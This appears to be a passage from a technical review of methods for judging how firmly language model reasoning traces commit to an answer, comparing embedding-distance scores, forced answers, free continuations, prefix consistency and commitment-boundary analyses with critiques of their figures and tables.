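Some methods use embeddings but no candidate answers. *Distance Is All You Need* (2025) embeds several sampled answers, averages the embeddings and sums their distances from that average. A large sum indicates high uncertainty. This is a version of the agreement view that replaces votes with distances, and it doesn't use the reasoning trace.

In *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) embed each sentence of the trace, summarise the sequence of embeddings with a few statistics, and train a small predictor to judge whether the final answer is right. On average, its predictions matched the marking for 77% to 79% of answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen-Max. The best alternative for each model averaged 59% to 60% on GPT-5.4 and Qwen-Max, and 55% on Claude.

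Most of that lead comes from questions about long documents, where the predictor matched the marking 81% to 99% of the time and the alternatives only 5% to 17%. Such low figures suggest that nearly all of these answers were marked wrong, while the alternatives accepted nearly all of them. A predictor that rejected every answer about a long document would do very well here, and embeddings make it easy to recognise what kind of question a trace is about. On general knowledge and on logic and code, where this shortcut would help less, the predictor was 9 to 19 percentage points worse than the best alternative. Calculating AUROC separately for each dataset would show whether the predictor can tell right answers from wrong ones among similar questions.

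### Shared vocabulary and tightly clustered options

A trace's embedding can be close to an option's for reasons unrelated to the trace's reasoning. If a question describes a patient with a lung infection and one option is "lung abscess", any text about the question will share a word with that option. The options alone can also reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and it was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing gives about 10%. If correct options tend to be worded differently from wrong ones, they may also tend to be closer to any passage of reasoning.

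Raw distances are also hard to compare between questions. The names of four closely related diseases have embeddings that are close together, so even a decisive trace will be only slightly nearer to one of them. The embeddings of four unrelated diseases are far apart, and a trace may be much nearer to one by accident. In the tests with paragraphs as anchors, the most common answer was right for 70% of the GPQA questions with the most spread-out anchors and 45% of those with the most tightly clustered anchors. On MedQA, it was right for 85% of the questions in both groups.

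Boubnovski Martell and colleagues correct for these effects with a null-standardised margin. They take the gap between the two nearest options and compare it with what unrelated traces produce:

$$\tilde D = \frac{(D_{(2)} - D_{(1)}) - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

$D_{(1)}$ and $D_{(2)}$ are the smallest and second-smallest distances. The mean $\mu_q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$ come from traces written for other questions but measured against this question's options.

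In the worked example, the gap is 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04. If the options are tightly clustered and unrelated traces have an average gap of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the margin is 3, which is strong evidence that the trace favours option A. If the options are far apart and unrelated traces have an average gap of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the margin is −0.5, and the same gap is no evidence that the trace favours A.

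This correction should work well for clustering and for options that are close to medical or scientific writing in general. I expect it to help less with words that an option shares with its own question, because traces for other questions mostly don't contain those words.

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tried to pick out each correct answer from among the answers to similar questions, using either its closeness to the question or its closeness to the end of the reasoning. For Gemini on GPQA, the AUROC was 0.665 with the question and 0.797 with the reasoning. On a held-out part of MedQA, the figures were 0.798 and 0.924. The reasoning adds a good deal, but some of the signal is already in the question. This task is also easier than choosing between four options for the same question, because answers to other questions are often on a different topic.

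### Closeness to an answer that the trace rejects

Even after a perfect correction for topic, a trace's embedding could still be close to that of an answer the trace argues against, because embedding models handle negation badly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that the embeddings of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this negation blindness and treats it as a general weakness of current embedding models.

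Boubnovski Martell and colleagues similarly write of their own method that embedding geometry can show which option is on-topic but not whether it is correct. The method probably works as well as it does because the last lines of most traces discuss the answer that follows. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes further training that makes embedding models more sensitive to negation and hedging, and a model trained this way would be a natural choice for this method.

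### The word-masking test

The distance score might also depend only on matching medical terms. To check this, the researchers replaced the content words in the MedQA material with meaningless codes and embedded it again. In one version, each word had the same code in every question, and in a stricter version, they drew new codes for each question. The table shows the AUROC of the distance score.

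| Masking | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.848 | 0.760 |
| Same codes for all questions | 0.642 | 0.727 |
| New codes for each question | 0.673 | 0.666 |

Gemini's score loses about half of its advantage over chance when each question gets new codes. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues treat the rest as a lower bound on how much of the signal comes from the structure of the reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the remaining signal may come from traces that repeat the words of an option. Within a single question, a word keeps its code. If "pneumonia" becomes "bx7" in both the trace and the option, the embedding model has no information that the word names a disease, but it can still match the two strings. Repeated words would still be some evidence of commitment, since the model was not given the options and must have produced the words itself. But a user could detect the repetition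 by counting shared words, without embeddings. Comparing the distance score with that count would show how much the embeddings add.

### Other embedding models and a weaker reasoner

The results don't appear to depend on some similarity between Gemini and the main embedding model, both of which Google makes. The slope stayed negative and significant with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and with E5-large-v2, an open embedding model. The signal was weaker with E5, however. In a test on about 200 questions per setting, the distance score from four traces beat the vote share from eight samples in five of six settings, but its median lead was only 0.027, and it was behind for Gemini on GPQA. The choice of embedding model therefore affects how useful the score is, and a user should test it before relying on it.

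The reasoning model matters more. The researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, using five traces per question and Claude's paragraphs as anchors.

| Dataset | Nearest option correct | Slope | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67% | −23.7 | 0.757 (0.686 to 0.819) |
| MMLU-Pro | 31% | −11.4 | 0.626 (0.542 to 0.711) |
| GPQA | 33% | −7.0 | 0.541 (0.458 to 0.620) |

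With the same anchors, Gemini's slopes were −64 on MedQA, −52 on MMLU-Pro and −71 on GPQA. Llama's traces were still closer to the correct option than expected by chance, but on GPQA the score barely distinguished Llama's right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers say that distances can show when a model is converging on the right answer but can't make it converge. This is reasonable, but the low AUROC on GPQA doesn't show whether Llama's traces never settled on an answer or settled firmly on wrong ones. If they never settled, the distances to the options should have been nearly equal.

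### Which answer the score describes

The main score estimates the probability that the nearest option is correct, but that option may not be the model's answer. If a trace concludes with 22 but its penultimate window is spent ruling out 24, the method may pick 24 and score that instead. The AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.82 therefore measure how well the score separates the method's correct picks from its incorrect ones. In later experiments with generated candidates, the nearest candidate matched the most common answer on 94% of questions, so the difference may not matter often. It probably matters most for wavering traces, which are the ones a user wants to find.

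A user can avoid the problem by identifying the model's answer first and then reading off the probability of that option. If the answer in the worked example was B, its score would be 0.21 rather than the 0.58 that belongs to A. Language models can easily match an answer to an option. Chandak and colleagues found that even a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters could judge almost perfectly whether a free-form answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference answer. Embeddings are therefore unnecessary for identifying which answer a trace gave, and are useful only if the distances also show how firmly the trace settled on it.

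Fitting the slope also requires questions with known answers. The slope doesn't affect which option the method picks, but it can change which of two questions scores higher. For example, at a slope of −25, a question with distances of 0.30, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.50 scores higher than the worked example, at 0.67 against 0.58, because two of its options are so far away. At −100, the worked example scores higher, at 0.98 against 0.95, because the gap between its two nearest options is larger.

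The fitted slopes in the main test were similar across both datasets and both models, so a user with the same embedding model and option texts could perhaps reuse one. Reusing a slope with other anchors would be unsafe, since the slopes with Claude's paragraphs were −52 to −71. A user could also rank questions by the gap between the two nearest options, which requires no slope. Someone interested only in commitment could fit the slope to predict the model's own final answers instead of the correct ones, which wouldn't require marked questions.

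### Missing questions and hidden reasoning

The GPQA result for Gemini uses only 117 of the 198 questions. To compute the agreement scores, the researchers asked the model to shorten the answer in each trace to a phrase, and they dropped every question where this failed for any of the four traces. They lost 81 questions for Gemini but only 11 for Claude, and one or two on MedQA. Some of Gemini's traces may have been hard to shorten because they didn't reach a clear answer. If so, the test left out many of the cases where commitment was weakest. The missing questions probably didn't create the result, because the test with Claude's paragraphs as anchors used 194 GPQA questions and had an AUROC of 0.753. But they do make the figure of 0.710 less reliable.

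Hiding the options also limits which questions the method can handle. Many exam questions use the phrase "which of the following" and make no sense without the options. Raman and colleagues removed questions that referred to their options or had incomplete wording, which reduced MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130.

The prompt in these experiments told the models to write their reasoning in their visible replies, which is why the method could run on hosted models. If a model reasons in hidden text first, the windows cover only its later explanation, which may not show any earlier wavering.

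### Questions without a list of options

Most questions people ask a model don't come with answer options, so the anchors have to come from somewhere else. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used candidate answers proposed by a second model, either Gemini or Claude. They tested Gemini, Claude and Llama as reasoners on three datasets. Across the 18 combinations of reasoner, dataset and anchor model, the AUROC of the distance-based score ranged from 0.58 to 0.81, with a median of 0.66. This score also included two measures of how the reasoner's votes were spread, so distances alone might have done worse.

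On GPQA, the AUROC depended heavily on which model supplied the candidates. With candidates from Gemini, it was 0.81 for Gemini's traces, 0.80 for Claude's and 0.68 for Llama's. With candidates from Claude, it was 0.66, 0.68 and 0.59. The score therefore partly measures the quality of another model's guesses.

A list of guesses can also leave out the answer that the trace settles on. If the second model proposes 24, 23 and 12 for the clock question and the trace concludes with 22, the softmax will still divide the whole probability among the three candidates. The Bayesian version of the method can allow for the possibility that none of the candidates is right, but someone has to decide how likely that is. A simple precaution is to add the final answer of each sampled trace to the list. Unlike the anchors that failed in the earlier test, these would be a shared set of rival answers against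 which every trace could be measured.

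## The view that commitment shows when a trace is cut short

Researchers have to interpret hedges, self-reports and embeddings, for example by deciding what "maybe" means. They can avoid this by testing what the model does. They stop the trace at some point and see which answer the model gives. If the reasoning about the clock has settled on 22, the model should give 22 when interrupted, and it should reach 22 again if it resumes from the same point. If the reasoning has not settled, the answers should vary.

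Unlike a count of final answers, the test can also measure commitment at one point in a single trace. Resuming a trace several times from the middle would show whether the answer was already settled by then.

### Forced answers and free continuations

Researchers can get an answer from a partial trace in two ways. For a forced answer, they append text that demands one immediately, which shows what the model would answer at the cut. For a free continuation, they add nothing and let the model resume reasoning until it reaches an answer, possibly thousands of tokens later, which shows where the reasoning leads from the cut.

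In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every step of its traces. The answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. They think much of a trace may explain a decision the model has already made.

A single forced answer is an unreliable sign that it's safe to stop, however. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, tested a rule that stops as soon as the model is confident in one forced answer. On hard mathematics problems, a small Llama model trained by DeepSeek was right 44% of the time with this rule and 55% with full reasoning. Their own method looks at the last $k$ steps and gives each candidate answer $a$ the score

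$$S(a) = \alpha \, \frac{n_a}{k} + (1-\alpha)\, \bar c_a$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of those steps at which the forced answer was $a$, $\bar c_a$ is the model's average confidence at those steps, computed from token probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of each part. If four of the last five forced answers are 22, with an average confidence of 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the score is 0.85. Stopping once the best score passed a threshold saved 21% to 30% of the tokens on mathematics, depending on the model, and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 to 2 points.

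### Eight continuations from each of nine points

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared free and forced answers. They tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, each with thinking on and off, and gpt-oss-120b, mainly on MATH-500. They cut each full trace at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length, and drew eight free continuations from each cut. They also forced an answer at each cut by appending "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box.

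A trace counts as committed from the first cut at which enough of the eight continuations give the right answer. The threshold is six for gpt-oss-120b and for the Qwen models with thinking on, and seven for the Qwen models with thinking off. On average, Qwen3-32B with thinking on reached its threshold after 25% of the trace, and Qwen3-8B with thinking off after 48%.

Because this score counts right answers, a trace that settled firmly on a wrong answer would score zero. Wang and Zhu propose an early-exit rule that instead counts how many continuations agree with each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. The software draws eight continuations from the 10% cut. If enough of them agree, it returns their majority answer and abandons the original trace. Otherwise it tries the next cut, and if no cut passes, it uses the answer from the full trace. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on,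 the rule matched the 82% accuracy of full traces while skipping 72% of the original trace.

The saving is limited because the continuations have to finish before anyone can compare their answers. On 100 problems, continuations from the 10% cut averaged 2,276 tokens, while the rest of the original trace averaged 2,163. Even in parallel, eight continuations would take about as long as finishing the original trace, and they would use more than eight times as many tokens. On these figures, the rule saves no time when it stops at the first cut, as it usually does.

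At the 10% cut, with thinking on, Qwen3-32B's continuations passed the threshold on 70% of the 500 problems, but its forced answers were right on only 34%. On 208 problems (42% of the total and about 59% of those that passed), the continuations passed but the forced answer was wrong. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the correct answer before it can output it.

### Two failures and a bound

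Wang and Zhu give two examples in which all eight continuations from the 10% cut were right but the forced answer was wrong.

- **A dropped sign.** The problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The forced answer was 50, and it was still 50 after 80% of the trace.
- **An intermediate value.** For $f(x) = 2^x$, the problem asks for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$. The four steps give 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. The forced answer was 4, the result of the second step.

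They explain these failures by the appended text, which puts the model in a situation unlike its normal reasoning. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from free continuations of a partial trace, and $Q$ the distribution of forced answers from the same trace. The total-variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers:

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

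One possible choice of $A$ is the set that contains only the correct answer $a^*$. The maximum can't be smaller than the value for this one set, so

$$P(a^*) - Q(a^*) \le d_{TV}(P, Q)$$

which completes the proof. Wang and Zhu list a recovery rate of 75% for free continuations of Qwen3-32B's traces at the 10% cut. With forced answers right 34% of the time, the two distributions must be at least 0.41 apart on average.

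The bound is correct, but it holds for any two ways of getting an answer, so it doesn't identify the cause of the gap. Besides the appended text, the two methods differ in that a free continuation gives the model over 2,000 more tokens to work out the answer, while a forced answer gives it none. The second example looks like a calculation the model hadn't finished. The first example is better evidence for Wang and Zhu's explanation, because the wrong sign persisted so late in the trace.

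The wording of the demand for an answer affects how often the forced answer is right. On 100 problems, with the same model and the same cut, forced-answer accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% across five wordings. By comparison, 80% of the free continuations were right. A wrong forced answer early in a trace is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning is uncommitted.

### Solving the problem afresh

A more basic objection to the free continuations is that the model may not have decided on an answer when the trace is cut. One tenth of an average Qwen3-32B trace is about 290 tokens, in which the model may have done little more than restate the problem. If all eight continuations then reach the right answer, this may show only that the model can solve the problem.

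One can test this by comparing the continuations with runs that start from scratch, as Wang and Zhu do in an appendix. Their comparison covers only the problems that a model solved at least once in its original full runs.

| Model and benchmark | Eight fresh runs, majority vote | Continuations from 10% | Continuations from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on, MATH-500 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
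| Qwen3-32B, thinking on, GPQA | 71.5% | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on, GPQA | 64.2% | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.3% | 81.7% | 87.1% |

The first tenth of the trace adds between 0.2 and 3.4 points. The comparison slightly understates this gain, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than the average run. Still, without the partial trace, the model could have worked out most of what the continuations recover at 10%. Ordinary ability is also enough to explain why 70% of problems passed the threshold, since the model's accuracy in full runs is 82%.

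Wang and Zhu argue that the partial trace matters much more on hard questions. They cite another comparison, in which a majority vote over eight fresh runs of Qwen3-32B scored 71.8% on MATH-500 and 53.0% on GPQA, far below their early-exit rule. But single runs of the same model scored 82% and 81%, and a vote over eight runs is unlikely to do worse than one run. Multiplying 87.6% by 82% gives 71.8%, which suggests that the vote got no credit for problems outside the solvable subset, so the figures in the table are a better guide.

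Two other results fit the objection. On 50 problems, about 90% of continuations were right after only 2% of the trace, or roughly 60 tokens. When Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the tokens in the first tenth of the trace with random ones, recovery fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They take the small drop as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the partial trace, but one would also expect a small drop if the model barely uses it.

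The problems that the model got wrong give better evidence of commitment. Wang and Zhu measured how often pairs of continuations agreed with each other, whether or not they were right. On 83 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, agreement was about 99% at the 10%, 30% and 50% cuts. On 17 that it got wrong, agreement rose from 67% to 79% to 87% over the same cuts. Easy problems can't show when the reasoning settled, because almost every run gives the same answer. On the harder ones, the trace does seem to narrow the model's answers as it goes on, although 17 problems is a small sample.

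Agreement alone can miss a change in the model's preferred answer. If a model gives 24 with 60% probability and 22 with 40% at one step, then reverses those probabilities at the next, agreement is 60% at both steps. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) therefore tracks the probability of every candidate answer as the trace grows. In tests on open-weight models, it found that these probabilities could change in quite different ways across traces with the same final answer and similar entropy.

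### Swapped and shuffled traces

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested how much forced answers depend on the reasoning before them. They cut traces from Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b at fixed lengths and forced the models to answer multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They then replaced each partial trace with other text of the same length. The table shows how often the forced answer was right.

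| Text before the forced answer | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| The original partial trace | 52% | 39% |
| The same tokens in random order | 43% | 33% |
| Random tokens | 39% | 31% |
| Part of a trace for another question | 34% | 21% |

The original trace beats the swapped one by 18 points for both models, so the forced answers draw on reasoning about the question. If they came from the question alone, all four rows would be about the same. But the swapped trace did worse than random tokens, which suggests it misled the models, so random tokens are probably the fairer baseline. Against them, the original trace adds 13 points for Qwen3-14B and 8 for gpt-oss-20b. Shuffling the trace's tokens leaves a third or less of that gain, so most of the benefit depends on their order.

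Much of the accuracy doesn't depend on the trace. When forced to answer before any reasoning, Qwen3-14B was right on 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Its accuracy rose to 60.0% after 512 tokens and 76.6% after 8,192, close to the 76.8% it reached with full traces. Carlon and colleagues write that such tests measure "which answer is available, not when the model decided".

The same caution applies to the early decisions that Datta and colleagues report. If the forced answer never changes, the model may have decided at the start, or it may have made a good first guess and then checked it properly. Contrary evidence in the trace could have changed the answer only in the second case.

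Carlon and colleagues also took Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them early and let the model continue. Depending on the setting, it returned to the same wrong answer 36% to 56% of the time. This could be commitment carried over from the partial trace, but a model prone to a particular mistake would often repeat it in a fresh run too.

### Whether the original answer comes back

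A sharper test uses questions on which the model's traces reach different answers. If one trace ended in 24 and another in 22, and each keeps leading to its original answer when cut short, ability can't explain the difference, because the question and the model are the same.

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at 75% of its length, drew one free continuation and checked whether the original answer came back. They tested five open-weight reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science problems, using only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Correct answers came back 45% to 96% of the time and wrong ones 14% to 62%. Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

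Prefix consistency turns this into a confidence score. With one continuation, an answer scores 1 if it comes back and 0.5 if it doesn't. Let $r_C$ be the share of correct answers that come back and $r_W$ the share of wrong ones. A correct answer outscores a wrong one with probability $r_C(1-r_W)$, and ties count as half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = r_C(1-r_W) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r_C r_W + (1-r_C)(1-r_W)\right] = \frac{1 + r_C - r_W}{2}$$

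Iwase and colleagues calculate the AUROC separately for each problem and average the results. Their AUROCs therefore can't be compared with most of those in earlier sections, which also depend on how well a score separates easy questions from hard ones. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, ahead of stated confidence and several scores based on token probabilities.

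They also varied the cut for gpt-oss-20b. These are the results on AIME problems:

| Cut | Correct answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.0% | 17.1% | 0.780 |
| 50% | 78.6% | 28.6% | 0.750 |
| 75% | 87.8% | 42.6% | 0.726 |

The return rates are good evidence that a trace gradually commits the model to its answer, because they would be the same at every cut if each continuation solved the problem afresh. They also show that commitment can come late. When a trace had originally ended in a wrong answer and was cut three-quarters of the way through, the model reached a different answer more than half the time. On the science problems, only 14% of wrong answers came back from that point. Wang and Zhu found much earlier commitment, probably because the models can solve most of MATH-500 reliably, whereas Iwase and colleagues kept only problems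 with mixed results.

The AUROC doesn't rise with the length of the partial trace, however. On AIME it is highest at the earliest cut, and on the other three benchmarks it changes little or peaks in the middle. The score's ability to pick out correct answers may therefore come mostly from having a second sample. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and each of five wrong answers 10% of the time. A second run from scratch would repeat a correct answer with probability 0.5 and a wrong one with probability 0.1, for an AUROC of 0.70. The earliest cut Iwase and colleagues tried was 25%, so their experiment doesn't show how well a run from scratch would do.

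The useful measure of commitment is how much a partial trace raises the chance of its own final answer. If 30% of fresh runs give 24, and 80% of continuations from the middle of a trace that ended in 24 do, the first half of that trace has added 50 percentage points. This comparison uses only text and works for wrong answers as well as right ones. It requires two sets of samples, and with eight in each, the difference would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points.

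### Text, token probabilities and resumable traces

Some versions of these tests read token probabilities instead of written answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a typical set-up for DeepSeek-R1. The software ends the reasoning early, opens an answer field and reads the probabilities of the four option letters if they are among the 20 most likely tokens.

| Test | Text the researcher adds | Token probabilities needed? |
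|---|---|---|
| Free continuations, as in Wang and Zhu | None | No |
| Prefix consistency, as in Iwase and colleagues | None | No |
| Written forced answers, as in Wang and Zhu | A demand for an answer | No |
| Forced answers over several steps, as in Li and colleagues | A demand for an answer | Yes, for the confidence part |
| Probabilities of the options, as in Carlon and colleagues and *Reasoning Theater* | An end to the reasoning and the start of an answer | Yes |

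Text is often enough to find out which answer a model would give. When Carlon and colleagues compared levels of reasoning effort in the gpt-oss models, accuracy differed by 14.5 to 26.3 points when measured with option probabilities and by 15.5 to 25.9 points when measured with short written answers.

Every test in the table needs an interface that can resume a partial trace. The large hosted models don't offer one, although Wang and Zhu say their method works on closed models such as Claude. Iwase and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can also read its logits, so the text-only versions are mainly useful when a company hosting such a model lets customers continue a partial trace but doesn't return token probabilities.

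## Which part of a trace carries the signal

The answer in a trace usually settles well before the passage most closely tied to the correct option. When a trace is cut at successive points, the model's own probabilities usually show the answer settling around the middle, or even in the first quarter. Embedding distances, however, predict the correct option best within the last 60 words or so.

When only the text is available, which lines to score depends on where the model commits to an answer. If it commits in the last lines, those are the lines to score. If it commits earlier, the last lines may only contain an answer it had already reached, and a score based on them can't distinguish a model that settled early from one that wavered until the end.

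### The window sweep

The main embedding score in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* uses the second-to-last window of each trace. To check this choice, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues refitted the slope using one 30-word window at a time, with five traces for each of about 200 questions per dataset. A more negative slope means closeness to an option is stronger evidence that the option is correct.

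| Dataset and model | Slope, third-to-last window | Slope, second-to-last window | Slope, last window | Nearest option correct, last window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Gemini | −48.9 | −43.4 | +22.1 | 21% |
| GPQA, Claude | −39.1 | −28.8 | +23.7 | 22% |
| MedQA, Gemini | not reported | −67.1 | −65.4 | 88% |
| MedQA, Claude | not reported | −57.8 | −62.7 | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | not reported | −56.5 | −52.6 | 55% |
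| MMLU-Pro, Claude | not reported | −50.0 | −49.1 | 52% |

The reported slopes don't support the paper's conclusion that the slope is steepest in the second-to-last window in all six cases. On GPQA, the slope is steeper one window earlier for both models. On MedQA with Claude, it is steeper in the last window. In the other three cases, the slope in the second-to-last window is steeper than in the last by only 0.9 to 3.9, and it could be steeper still in earlier windows, for which no slopes are given.

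Slopes are also an awkward way to compare windows. If every distance in a window were half as large, the fitted slope would double and the probabilities would stay the same. So a steep slope can mean that a window is informative, or only that its distances are close together. The AUROC at each position would be a better measure.

The slopes can't be compared with those in the main test either. At the same position, Gemini's slope on MedQA was −25 in the main test and is −67 here. An extra trace per question and a smaller set of questions seem unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the sweep may have used different anchors.

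On GPQA, where the sweep went back eight windows, the slope weakened steadily towards zero in the earlier windows. The signal is therefore stronger near the end of these traces than about 100 words before the end, but where exactly it peaks is uncertain.

### The reversal in the last window

On GPQA, but not on the other two datasets, the slope becomes positive in the last window, which means the correct option tends to be farther from the text than the wrong ones. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues explain the reversal as a sign of commitment, arguing that by the last 30 words the text is closest to whichever option the model has chosen, right or wrong.

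The models' accuracy makes it unlikely that the last window is closest to the chosen option. If it were, the nearest option should be correct about as often as the majority answer among four traces, which was right on 78% of GPQA questions for Gemini and 70% for Claude. The nearest option was correct only 21% to 22% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing.

These figures also limit how often the nearest option can have been the model's own answer. For Gemini, the limit is about 43% of questions: the 21% where the nearest option was correct, plus the 22% where Gemini was wrong. For Claude it is about 52%. (Another table in the paper gives lower accuracies, 65% and 51%, but these are still far above 21% and 22%.)

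An appendix gives a different explanation, that the closing words on GPQA restate the correct answer. But that would bring the last window closer to the correct option and make the slope more negative, which is the opposite of what happened.

The appendix also reports slopes of about +67 and +70 for questions where the nearest option is wrong. But this group excludes questions where the correct option is nearest, which pushes the slope upwards whatever the cause. The grouping also depends on which option the embedding method picked, so the slopes don't show what happens when the model itself is wrong.

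Counting how often the last window is closest to the model's own answer would test the first explanation directly. Without that count, the reversal remains unexplained and is weak evidence about when models commit. It may be an artefact of how GPQA traces end.

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used logits to find the sentence at which a trace settles on an answer. They tested three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA and the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic.

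They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the probability of the most likely next token, $p_i$, where $i$ is the number of sentences kept. A trace of $n$ sentences gives $n+1$ values, starting with $p_0$ for no reasoning at all. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Suppose the values for a trace about the clock are 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.90. The rises are 0.02, 0.08, 0.58 and 0.03, followed by a fall of 0.01. The boundary is the third sentence, and its rise of 0.58 is about seven times the next largest.

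Since $p_i$ is the probability of whichever token is most likely, a sharp rise could also mean the model has become confident in a wrong intermediate answer. Scalena and colleagues also had the model write out its answer at each cut and checked whether it matched the final one. When $p_i$ passed the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with full reasoning, they labelled the answer a final guess if it matched and a mid-guess if it didn't.

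In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so most of the change usually happened in a single sentence. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint in every trace analysed.

The point where the answer settled depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

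These figures describe a selected set of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped three kinds:

- traces for questions the model already answered correctly with no reasoning
- traces in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5
- traces in which a different intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 both begin with "4" for Qwen3-14B

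The first rule removes many cases where the answer was settled from the start, so the average boundary would probably be earlier if all traces were included. The second removes traces in which confidence hardly changed, which makes a large jump more likely among the rest. As described, it also removes almost every trace that ended in a wrong answer, so we can learn little from the results about how models settle on mistakes. The third rule affected about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's 90 traces on AIME.

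### Corrupting the numbers before and after the boundary

If the answer depends on the text before the boundary, corrupting that text should change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by shifting some numbers up or down by at most 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

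| Share of numbers changed | Original answer preserved, corrupted before the boundary | Original answer preserved, corrupted after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Corrupting the later numbers still left the model an intact derivation of the answer to read. The test that corrupted the earlier numbers also deleted the later text, where the model might have repeated the calculation and caught the error. Corrupting the early numbers while keeping the rest of the trace would make the comparison fairer.

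The later text also has some influence. Changing half of its numbers led the model to give a different answer 28% of the time, even though everything before the boundary was intact. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it doesn't affect the answer, but "much less influential" would be more accurate for this test.

Their experiment on stopping early suggests the same. They trained a small classifier to recognise the boundary from the model's internal activations and used it to stop gpt-oss-20b on new MATH-500 problems. Stopping at the first signal, typically one sentence after the boundary, saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy of full traces. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Some of the loss comes from the classifier firing too early, but some of the reasoning after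 the boundary may still matter.

### Hedging on both sides of the boundary

Models keep hedging after they have settled on an answer. Scalena and colleagues counted how often words such as "wait", "but" and "check" appeared among the first three words of a sentence. The rates were similar before and after the model settled, and no word's rate changed in the same direction for all three models.

This limits what a hedge count can show. A "wait" before the boundary may lead the model to change its answer, while one after it usually leads to a check that confirms the answer, and a reader can't distinguish the two from the words alone. The last hedge is therefore a poor guide to when the model settled. The result is still consistent with the evidence that traces with fewer hedges are more often right, since that evidence compares whole traces.

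Length is more clearly related to wavering. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, those with at least one intermediate guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Median length rose from 252 tokens for traces with no intermediate wrong answers to over 1,000 for traces with more than six. This may partly explain why trace length works as a confidence score. On AIME, the relationship was not statistically significant, perhaps because the problems differ so much in how much work they need.

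### Confidence leaps

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) also found sudden changes. In *Confidence Leaps in LLM Reasoning*, they argue that a model's confidence often rises in one leap rather than gradually. They split traces from three open models wherever a paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "However", forced an answer at each split and read the probabilities of the four options.

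In GPQA traces where Qwen3-32B's forced answer changed exactly once, and changed to the correct answer, that answer's probability rose by an average of 0.69 between one split and the next. These jumps were spread over the whole length of the trace, so no fixed cut-off would catch them.

The researchers also say that large leaps occur almost exclusively in switches to the correct answer, but they tracked only the probability of the correct answer, which can't leap when the model switches to a wrong one. Their data therefore don't show whether models settle on mistakes just as suddenly.

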